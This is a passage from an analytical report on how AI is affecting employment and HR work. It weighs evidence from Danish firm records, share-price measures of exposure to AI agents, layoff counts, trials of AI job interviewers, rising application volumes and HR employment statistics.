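Danish records, by contrast, show a decline only at smaller firms. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and monthly wage records to count their staff. They measured how far each firm's employment fell below its own earlier trend, then compared adopters with non-adopters. Adopters had fallen 6% further below trend than non-adopters after two years, and 11% further by late 2025.

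The whole employment gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff, and employment fell furthest behind in AI-exposed occupations. Pay didn't change, which agrees with Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier result for Danish chatbot users.

However, a firm's earlier trend may not predict its later growth well. Small firms often expand quickly for a few years and then level off. If they tend to try new software while they are expanding, their growth would slow after adoption even if AI had no effect. Bonin and colleagues also find that the adopters are too small to affect national employment noticeably. Denmark's AI-exposed industries have lost jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the loss.

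### Exposure to agents, inferred from share prices

Most of these records contain little information about AI agents, which spread mainly after the autumn of 2025. Firms rarely publish how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each firm's exposure from the stock market. They reasoned that if investors expect agents to affect a company's profits, its share price should move when people use agents more.

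1. The economists measured how fast the use of agents on OpenRouter grew each week.
2. For each listed firm, they checked over 26 weeks whether its shares did better or worse than the overall market would predict when agent use grew quickly:

   firm's return = a + β × growth in agent use + b × market return + unexplained part.

3. They used β as the firm's exposure. It is positive if the shares tend to do well when agent use grows quickly, and negative if they tend to do badly.
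4. They ranked firms by β and compared the later growth in their job advertisements, using 34.8 million advertisements from 1,784 listed companies.

Job advertisements grew by 2.11% less over the next six months, and 3.20% less over nine, at firms whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher. Exposure to AI use in general didn't predict slower growth after controlling for exposure to agents. Advertised wages didn't fall.

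They then focused on Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's programming agent, released on 29 September 2025. They fixed each firm's exposure just before the release so that later share-price movements couldn't affect it. Before the release, exposed firms' job advertisements had not grown significantly faster or slower than other firms'. Over the following six months, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.73% less growth in job advertisements. The next table breaks this down by type of job.

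| Type of advertisement | Difference for that type | Difference for the firm's other advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Junior job titles | −3.5% | −4.6% |
| Senior job titles | −0.5% | −5.1% |
| At least six years' experience required | −0.4% | −5.2% |

The results for senior jobs and jobs requiring long experience are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But advertisements with junior titles fell no more than a firm's other advertisements, so mid-level jobs must have declined too. If agents caused the decline, they are already affecting more than junior jobs.

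Whether AI agents caused the hiring cuts depends on whether β measures real exposure to them. There is some evidence that it does, because firms with a higher β were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings. But share prices respond to everything that affects profits. Investors may favour a company because they expect it to cut costs. If its shares rise while agent use is growing, the company will seem exposed to agents, and its later hiring cuts will look like an effect of AI. Borri and colleagues recognise this problem, and measuring exposure before the release only reduces it.

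The 26 weeks before the release were also unusual. Agent use on OpenRouter more than doubled from April to May 2025 and then nearly halved in June, which probably had a large effect on the exposures. Share prices were reacting to US tariffs at about the same time. Controlling for the overall market doesn't remove differences in how badly tariffs hurt each firm, though comparing firms within the same industry helps.

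Even if β is accurate, exposure alone explains less than 1% of the variation between firms in how their job advertisements changed after the release. A firm may also advertise less because it has fewer departing staff to replace, and less exposed firms may have hired the people that more exposed firms didn't.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' announcements seem to offer a more direct measure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 75,321 in November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the cuts and economic conditions for a third, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

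CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November and 142,393 since January, a fifth of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier. Even if all these jobs were white-collar, they would make up less than half a percent of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States.

The monthly figures vary too much to show a trend. By July employers had attributed 112,713 of the year's job cuts to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn't buying* (2026). Subtracting this and the November figure from the total leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October combined.

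A few large companies can cause such a jump. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 job cuts in November, the most of any industry. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for many of those cuts, since it said that month it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Cuts like these can take years to carry out, and automation in factories and warehouses may have little to do with generative AI.

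The count also depends on employers' honesty. Human Resources Director points out that it records the reasons employers give for job cuts, without independently checking them. Employers may cite AI because it sounds better than over-hiring or falling sales. The article suggests checking whether a plan names the work that AI will change, since a plan that can't do so looks much like ordinary cost cutting. It also quotes an economist at Lightcast, a firm that collects job advertisements, who sees no mass replacement of workers in the data.

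The totals fit the suspicion that employers are relabeling other kinds of cuts as AI cuts, but they don't prove it. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% in the first 11 months of 2026, while those attributed to AI rose. However, more than half of the overall fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% after an exceptional 2025. In technology, where AI is a more plausible reason, Blumenfeld reports 16% more cuts than a year before.

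Some employers have the opposite incentive, because blaming AI can anger staff and customers. More importantly, most studies of adopters have found that they recruit fewer graduates, which these counts miss because there is nothing to announce.

### What executives report and expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

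Executives presumably know whether they have carried out large layoffs. But they may not notice that a department has hired two juniors instead of three, and they use AI themselves for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Large job losses across most of these firms are therefore unlikely, but the survey is compatible with a modest decline in junior hiring.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. If firms pass the whole productivity gain on to customers as lower prices, the formula used for the translation agency gives a price elasticity of roughly 0.6, because output grows only a little over half as much as productivity. Executives therefore seem to expect that customers won't buy enough extra to keep everyone employed. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither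 group has a good way of knowing, but the executives' expectations are more likely to affect hiring because they make the hiring decisions.

Firms don't always carry out their plans to cut jobs. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual McKinsey surveys. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the later one, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change in total employment. The respondents may not have been the same people, so the surveys don't show how many individual forecasts failed. Still, the gap is a good reason not to count announced cuts as jobs already lost. AI agents have spread since then, so the gap is a weaker guide to the coming year.

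## How AI changes the work of recruiters and HR departments

When a firm recruits fewer junior employees, its HR staff have fewer vacancies to fill. The number of HR staff it needs also depends on how much work each hire takes and how much of the department's other work AI can do.

| Task | AI's role so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing job advertisements | Helps by drafting the text | Randomised trial |
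| Searching for candidates | Helps by recommending people and drafting messages to them | Mostly from older software |
| Screening applications | Helps by scoring applicants | Field experiments in technology jobs |
| Interviewing | Does the whole task for some jobs | Large randomised trial |
| Deciding whom to hire | Supplies information, but people decide | Field experiments |
| Answering staff questions | Does the routine part | Company claims |
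| Payroll and records | Adds little to ordinary software | Weak |
| Training | Helps newcomers learn on the job | Customer-support study |
| Handling disputes | Neither does it nor clearly helps | None of the experiments covers it |

AI can also write interview questions and summarise transcripts, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. Any larger savings would probably come from interviewing, because it takes up much of a recruiter's time.

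### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested whether AI can take over job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The interviewer was an AI voice agent, which turns the applicant's speech into text, uses a language model to compose a reply, and converts the reply into speech. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

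1. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones: about 60% to the AI, 20% to a human recruiter, and 20% to a group that could choose.
2. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI.
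3. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills.
4. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job. Recruiters judged their own interviews, and the firm shared out the AI's interviews among them.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
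| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

Compared with human interviews, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. Most of the 18% increase in starts came from a 12% increase in offers. The rest came from a difference in how many people with offers started work, which was 68% after an AI interview and 65% after a human one. About 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups, so the AI interviews didn't improve one-month retention.

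The additional offers don't seem to result from recruiters becoming less strict. Weaker recruits would probably have left sooner or performed worse, and the 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% had predicted lower retention.

### What happened in the interviews

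Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants who spoke to the AI had longer exchanges with it and used fewer short fillers such as "yes" and "okay". Both patterns were associated with more job offers in the interviews that recruiters conducted. Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that it asks everyone much the same things but still responds to what each person says. With more than a hundred recruiters, interviews differ partly because of who conducts them, and the AI reduces that variation.

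The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only who held the interview. Recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended only 7% for this reason. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may therefore have gone on to the test and done well. Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions, so they may have learned less about the job, even if employers see this as efficient.

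Recruiters trusted the AI's interviews less than their own. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher, at an average of 2.01 on a three-point scale compared with 1.90 for their own, but the link between that score and a job offer was 30 to 50% weaker, depending on what else the analysis controls for. They relied more on the language test. Many office jobs have no such test, so recruiters for those jobs might want to repeat the interview themselves.

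The AI system failed in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. Yet 78% of the applicants who could choose picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could interview them at any hour. The way the firm offered the choice may also matter. Remote applicants chose the AI more often (82%) than those who came to an office (69%). A recruiter asked the office applicants which interviewer they wanted, while the AI itself telephoned the remote applicants who hadn't replied and asked them.

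Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had somewhat lower test scores. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a follow-up by Jabarian and Reshidi models an employer that treats this choice as information about the applicant. In the model, the employer hires more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

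### Where the saved time went

The AI interviewed applicants sooner, but they then waited longer for a decision. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from application to interview fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days, while the time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days. A recruiter can decide right after speaking to someone, whereas the recording and transcript of an AI interview wait in a queue for review. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures measure waiting time, not the hours recruiters spent on each review.

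The savings in money are also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter costs about $2.48 at low wages like those in the Philippines, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 once to set up the system. The number of interviews needed to recover that sum is

set-up cost ÷ (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview).

In the Philippines, the AI saves $1.18 per interview at its lowest price, so it recovers a $10,000 upfront cost after about 8,500 interviews. At the highest price it never pays for itself. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, about 2,000 interviews are enough at the lowest price. The calculation leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews. If reviewing an AI interview took an extra $1.18 of recruiter time, about half the price of a human interview in the Philippines, the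 saving there would disappear.

### From call centres to other jobs

PSG's vacancies suit an AI interviewer unusually well. Interviews are short and follow a fixed guide, and the job is talking to strangers. The firm also always has openings to fill, so its recruiters can make an offer to everyone above a certain standard. A company hiring one financial analyst makes one offer however many applicants do well, so it gains only if the interviews help it pick the best candidate. The Philippine results give little reason to expect that, because the AI moved applicants from low scores to medium ones and left the share with high scores unchanged.

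In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles. His caution carries some weight because he accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study and has no obvious reason to play down the technology.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines hiring for skilled technical jobs. It reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the four researchers. The platform's AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each skill and writes a report for the recruiter.

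The first experiment included 1,108 applicants for four software and data jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters drew up shortlists from résumés and an automatic résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report. Candidates were assigned to recruiters at random. Hiring managers who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed the finalists. They passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

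The second experiment tested the AI interview as part of ordinary recruitment for a junior web developer, with 34,493 applicants. The platform randomly selected 25,536 of them to invite to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to recruiters. Each group had 35 places in the final round. Hiring managers passed about 19 of the 35 finalists from the AI group and 12 of the 35 from the other group. The difference of about seven people could easily be luck. The AI group was also larger, so its best candidates could have been slightly better even if the interview had no effect.

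The evidence that the AI interview can detect false claims on résumés is more convincing. The job required three programming skills, and about 21% of the applicants who finished the AI interview had listed at least one that they couldn't demonstrate at all. An outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on this point.

The AI's reports are most useful for judging beginners, who have little else to show. Aka and colleagues trained a model on past records to predict who passes the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, the model ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time using conventional information and 79% of the time with the AI's report. For more experienced candidates, the report raised accuracy from 78% to 86%.

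Both experiments compare an AI interview with no interview at that stage, whereas the Philippine trial compared it with an interview by a person. In the second experiment, about 6,400 applicants spent a total of 3,200 to 4,300 hours completing the AI interview. No employer would pay recruiters to do that much interviewing to fill 35 places in a final round, so the AI was doing extra work rather than replacing a recruiter's. Much of the burden fell on the applicants, and three-quarters of those invited didn't finish.

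### Applicants who drop out

Applicants' reactions seem to depend on the kind of interview and on what other options they have. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to a one-way interview (recording answers to set questions without an interviewer), a live online interview or no interview. One-way interviews cut the share who continued by 53%, and live interviews by 20%. The best-qualified applicants were among those put off, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. In a separate survey experiment, people thought that one-way interviews were less fair and that employers invited more candidates to them.

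Telling jobseekers that AI is involved in hiring can also discourage them from taking part. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers. An employer that uses AI to save interview time may therefore lose good applicants without noticing, since people who withdraw rarely explain why.

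Avery and colleagues also had professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool score the same recorded answers. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' outcomes a year later, including whether they had found a job, whether they were employed and how senior they were. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they scored the rest. Shortlists based on the AI's scores contained more women and more candidates from under-represented racial groups. But the job outcomes don't measure how well applicants performed at work. Most Fortune 100 companies used this tool, so similar scores may have helped some applicants get their later jobs.

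### Why people still make the decision

The law is one obstacle to letting AI make hiring decisions, even if it can predict applicants' careers better than recruiters can. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, and its preamble lists online recruitment as an example. Under exceptions such as explicit consent, applicants can still contest the result and ask for a person to step in. A recruiter who approves every rejection without looking at it doesn't satisfy the rule, because regulators expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

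American law is less demanding on this point. New York City requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates, but it doesn't require a person to make the hiring decision. Employers are liable for unlawful discrimination whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant, so they have a reason to keep someone who can explain the decision.

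Employers may also keep people involved to protect their reputation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI had a higher opinion of the organisation if a manager had reviewed the rejection. But these reviews take time, and the number of applications that might need one is growing.

### More applications for each vacancy

AI has made it easier to apply for jobs as well as to process applications. The median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, according to figures that the HR software company Workday published in October 2026. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a post by Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks, reports these figures and adds that 84% of jobseekers said they had used AI tools in their search. Applications per job rose by 27% in financial services and by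 40% in technology and media.

If an AI tool let a recruiter read applications 25% faster, reading time per job would fall by only about 5%, because each job receives 19% more applications (1.19 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.95). In technology and media, reading time per job would rise by 12%.

In Britain, employers received 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3, according to the careers service Prospects Luminate. The figure, which comes from the Institute of Student Employers, then reached 140 and stayed there for two years. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026), by the institute's head of insights, still gave 140 as the average in April 2026.

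Language models are only part of the reason, since applications per vacancy also rise when there are more jobseekers for each job:

applications per vacancy = applications per jobseeker × jobseekers per vacancy.

Jobseekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic, according to LinkedIn's chief executive (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). If that increase held for British graduates since 2022/3, it would explain about half of the 63% rise in applications per vacancy, from 86 to 140. The rest would require about 25% more jobseekers per vacancy. Cuts in graduate hiring suggest that this ratio has grown. *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that graduate recruitment at 155 large British employers fell by 8% in a year. After three years of reduced hiring, several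 classes of graduates are competing for the same posts, according to *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* (HRreview).

### Cover letters lose their meaning

Recruiters used to learn something from a carefully written application, because few people would spend an hour on a letter for a job they had little chance of getting. Economists call this a signal, an action that takes effort and so reveals something the employer can't observe directly. Anyone can now produce the same letter in seconds with a language model, so recruiters learn less from it.

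In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small programming jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers with more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

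They then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had to choose mainly on price. Employers lost little, since they paid about 5% less for somewhat worse work.

The simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, but the actual loss seems to have been smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that writes proposals. The link between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer became 52% weaker, even for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which proposals had been written with it. Employers paid more attention to freelancers' reputation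 scores, which reflect their past work on the site. The number of people hired and their pay didn't change.

Relying on past work makes sense for the employer but hurts applicants who have none. AI could therefore make it harder for beginners to be noticed, even in occupations where it does none of their work. The skill ratings from an AI interview might partly offset this, since they were most informative for junior candidates.

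Help with writing doesn't always make job applications less informative. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) gave a random group of jobseekers software that improved the writing in their résumés. The experiment included nearly half a million people. Those who got the software were 8% more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with them, as Cui and colleagues note. The software didn't use generative AI. Correcting grammar makes an applicant's real experience easier to read about, whereas a generated cover letter can express an interest in the job that the applicant doesn't have.

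### Advertisements that lead to no hire

Employers' advertisements are losing information in the same way. In mid-2023, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) ran a trial on an online labour market. They offered a random group of employers who were new to the site an advertisement drafted by GPT-3.5 from a two-sentence description of the job. About three-quarters accepted the offer, and most of them posted the draft unedited.

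MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that an AI tool for drafting job posts cut writing time by 44% and made employers 19% more likely to post a job. But posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. These two effects almost exactly cancel out (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), so the tool didn't increase the number of people hired.

Many of the extra advertisements came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. Before AI, jobseekers could recognise a serious employer by a long, detailed advertisement, but the AI's drafts were all about the same length. They were also vaguer, with requirements such as a background in software engineering where an employer might have named the programming languages. Wiles and Horton estimate that the time jobseekers wasted on each advertisement was worth six times what the employer saved.

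A recruiter measured by the number of advertisements written would look far more productive with this tool, even if the firm hired no more people. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee for each AI draft, which might deter those who don't mean to hire. The models have improved since 2023 and could now prompt an employer for missing details, but a better draft wouldn't make the employer more serious about hiring. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that "ghost jobs", which employers advertise but don't mean to fill, are eroding jobseekers' trust, along with AI interviews and automatic rejections.

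### Staff questions, payroll, training and disputes

Outside recruitment, AI has probably advanced most in answering employees' routine questions. The best-known example is IBM's AskHR, an assistant that answers questions about topics such as leave and pay and carries out simple requests. IBM, which sells this kind of software, says AskHR handles 94% of common questions without passing them to a person. That figure doesn't show how many answers were right, and it may include questions from employees who gave up and asked a colleague instead.

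Generative AI has less to offer in payroll, because ordinary software already applies tax rules and calculates wages with little human work. A language model can still explain a payslip. In training, AI can shorten the time newcomers need to learn. The customer-support tool did this by passing on experienced workers' methods, though newcomers learned them on the job, without the HR department.

Handling disputes is the HR work least suited to automation. AI can summarise the documents in a complaint about a manager, but someone still has to find out what happened from people who disagree, and the employee will usually want to speak to a person with the power to act on the complaint.

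## Demand for recruiters and other HR staff

The number of recruiters a firm needs depends on how many people it hires and how much work each hire takes:

recruiters needed = hires per year × hours per hire ÷ hours per recruiter.

A firm that hires 1,000 people a year and spends 20 hours of recruiters' time on each needs 12.5 recruiters, if each recruiter works 1,600 hours a year. If it then hires 20% fewer people, and AI interviews and other tools cut the time per hire by 25%, it needs 7.5 recruiters (800 × 15 ÷ 1,600). But AI also brings in more applications. If sorting through them raises the time per hire to 25 hours instead, the firm needs 12.5 recruiters again, even though it makes 200 fewer hires.

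Hiring can fall by a fifth at a firm that is still growing. A firm with 5,000 employees that loses 15% of them each year and grows by 5% must hire 1,000 people. If only 12% leave and it grows by 4%, it hires 800. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, departures have slowed among workers of all ages since 2022, so recruiters may have lost work even at firms that cut no jobs.

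Other HR staff handle pay, benefits, training, complaints and legal compliance whether or not a firm is hiring, so demand for them depends more on the number of employees and on regulation. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, reports an average of 11.1 HR workers per 1,000 workers in the year to September 2025. The ratio was 24.7 in public administration and 21.9 in mining and oil and gas extraction, but 5.0 in construction and 3.6 in hotels and restaurants. Hotels and restaurants constantly replace staff, so they would rank near the top if hiring were the main influence. At the average ratio, the firm with 5,000 employees has about 55 HR workers, and losing five recruiters would shrink the department by 9%.

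### Employment up 16%, advertisements down 22%

SHRM's analysis of the Current Population Survey found that HR employment was about 16% higher in September 2025 than in February 2020. Most of the growth came after mid-2021, when employers were struggling to fill vacancies. By February 2024, HR employment was 17.2% above its pre-pandemic level, while total employment was up just over 2%. HR employment then fell only about 1% by September 2025.

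Advertisements for HR jobs have swung much further. Using Lightcast data, SHRM finds that new HR advertisements fell to just under 75% of their February 2020 level a year later, rose to more than 150% in 2022, and were at 78% in December 2025. Advertisements for all jobs peaked lower, at nearly 140%.

A small change in how many staff a firm needs can cause a large change in how many it advertises for. Suppose a fifth of the 12.5 recruiters in the example leave each year, so the firm normally advertises two or three posts. If hiring falls by 20%, the firm needs only 10 recruiters, which it can reach by not replacing those who leave that year, so it advertises no posts. If hiring rises by 20%, it needs 15 recruiters and has to advertise five posts, twice the usual number. HR advertisements are therefore a good sign of whether demand is rising or falling, but a poor measure of how many people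 work in HR.

By SHRM's figures, HR employment more than doubled between December 1994 and February 2020, growing by about 3.1% a year, while total employment grew by 1% a year. At 3.1% a year, HR employment would have been 13% above its February 2020 level in February 2024 (it was 17% above) and 19% above it in September 2025 (it was 16% above). HR departments seem to have outgrown the old trend during the hiring boom and then slipped slightly below it. The three-point shortfall from a 25-year trend is small, though, and SHRM notes that HR employment stalled or fell several times in that period.

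SHRM suggests that a cooler labour market, a correction after rapid growth, and AI may each have contributed to the recent dip, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It sells memberships and certificates to HR professionals, including a credential in AI, so it benefits if people believe that HR has a future and requires new skills. But its employment figures come from a public survey that others can check. They are 12-month averages, and the latest covers October 2024 to September 2025, so it includes little of the period in which AI agents spread.

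### Why assistants held up better than specialists

SHRM finds that since early 2024 employment of HR specialists and managers has slipped, while employment of HR assistants and clerks has been strong. If AI were simply taking over routine work, assistants should have lost jobs first, because they keep personnel records, post vacancies and collect résumés.

The hiring cycle is one possible explanation. Recruiters count as specialists, and specialists accounted for most of the growth during the boom, so a correction would affect them most. Firms may also be saving money by giving assistants some of the specialists' work, with AI to help them, much as the customer-support tool helped newcomers. SHRM's figures can't show whether this is happening. The strength in assistants' numbers could also be partly chance, because the group is so small that a household survey reaches few of them each month.

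The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects HR assistants to fare worse than HR specialists over the next decade. The table combines its *Employment Projections* (2026) with its occupational profiles, *Human Resources Specialists*, *Human Resources Managers* and *Information Clerks*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR specialists, including recruiters | 939,700 | 999,700 | +6% |
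| HR managers | 224,900 | 237,400 | +6% |
| HR assistants, except payroll | 96,500 | 90,500 | −6% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employees to handle more HR tasks themselves through self-service systems, which reduces the need for HR assistants. Ordinary software has been doing this for decades, and in SHRM's figures the number of assistants and clerks fell slightly between 1994 and 2020 while the rest of HR grew. For specialists, the bureau expects the number of HR workers per employee to stay the same or rise. It also expects firms that sell HR services to grow faster than in-house departments, because more companies are contracting the work out.

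These projections are weak evidence about AI because they assume that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. For recruiters in particular, the possibility of such rapid change matters more than a difference between 6% and 3.5% over ten years.

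### A boom in HR jobs?

The HR analyst Josh Bersin is much more optimistic in *Despite Massive AI Investments, HR Jobs Are Booming*, published in the summer of 2026. He also uses Lightcast data, but finds that HR advertisements have grown by about 1.2% a year over 20 years and by 6% in the last 24 months. On the job site Indeed, HR advertisements in June 2026 were at about 93% of their February 2020 level, while advertisements for all jobs were at 101%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm.

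| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | People employed in HR | February 2020 to September 2025 | +16% |
| SHRM | New HR advertisements | February 2020 to December 2025 | −22% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | HR advertisements on Indeed | February 2020 to June 2026 | −7% |
| Bersin | Advertisements for a wide range of HR jobs | The last 24 months | +6% |

The different starting dates explain much of the apparent conflict. SHRM compares today's advertisements with those before the pandemic, while Bersin measures growth over 24 months from 2024, when HR advertisements were close to their lowest point. If advertisements were at 74% of the pre-pandemic level then, growth of 6% would bring them to 78%. Bersin doesn't make clear whether the 6% is a total or a yearly rate, but even two years at 6% would bring them only to 83%. All three sources fit a partial recovery from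 a deep slump better than a boom.

Definitions of HR also differ. SHRM counts ten official HR occupations, while Bersin includes recruiters, training teams, HR technology jobs and "other HR professionals". Estimates of the profession's size therefore vary widely. The three occupations in the official projections have about 1.26 million jobs, SHRM's ratio implies roughly 1.8 million HR workers, and an analysis by a company that trains HR staff counts 3.88 million. Jobs in HR software or training may be growing while recruiting jobs are not, and a broad definition would average the two trends.

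Bersin also argues that HR is growing faster than the American workforce, but the argument wrongly compares job advertisements with employment. Advertisements measure how often employers look for someone, not how many people have jobs. If HR staff change employers more often, advertisements rise even though the number of HR jobs stays the same. SHRM's employment figures support the claim over a 30-year period, but not since early 2024.

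Bersin also reports that HR salaries rose 82% over the 20 years while prices rose 66%. That is a real gain of about 10%, and it may only reflect employers advertising more senior posts. He sells Galileo, an AI tool for HR departments, as well as a book and a certificate, so he has a financial interest in arguing that HR staff who use AI will thrive.

### Which HR jobs employers want

Bersin estimates that 30 to 40% of HR jobs are mainly administrative, such as HR assistant, recruiting coordinator and training administrator. He expects these titles to disappear as the people who hold them move to harder work. At Walmart and Standard Chartered, administrators who used to answer routine questions about benefits now spend more time on complicated cases. A few examples from large companies don't show how many administrators moved to harder work and how many lost their jobs.

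Van der Merwe's *HR Career Outlook 2026* examines seven months of US data from Revelio Labs, covering 54 HR roles and more than 162,000 open posts. The analysis comes from the Academy to Innovate HR (AIHR), which sells HR courses and recommends some of them to readers who want to move into the growing roles.

| Role | Change in demand |
|---|---|
| Payroll administrator | +137.6% |
| Organisational effectiveness specialist | +65.4% |
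| Learning and development specialist | +42.7% |
| Change management specialist | +21.6% |
| Recruitment coordinator | −11.8% |
| HR service desk agent | −38.3% |

The falls are in jobs where AI or ordinary software can do much of the work, such as answering routine questions from staff (service desk agents) or arranging interviews (recruitment coordinators). Payroll grew most, and van der Merwe suggests that new pay transparency rules may be the reason. If SHRM's group of assistants and clerks includes payroll clerks, growth in payroll may also help explain why that group held up.

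However, changes over about six months can be seasonal, and the number of advertisements for a role can easily double when there are few to begin with. The analysis is also inconsistent in places. It calls organisational effectiveness specialist the fastest-growing role, although payroll administrator grew twice as much.

Van der Merwe's figures probably overstate competition for HR jobs. They put the number of available candidates per opening at 5 for HR technologists, 117 for HR generalists and 757 for vice presidents of HR. With 8,985 openings for generalists, the ratio implies more than a million candidates, which exceeds the official count of all HR specialists. The "candidates" must therefore include people who already have such a job and aren't looking for another. A high ratio may only mean that people in the role rarely leave, or that employers fill it without advertising, as they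 often do for vice presidents.

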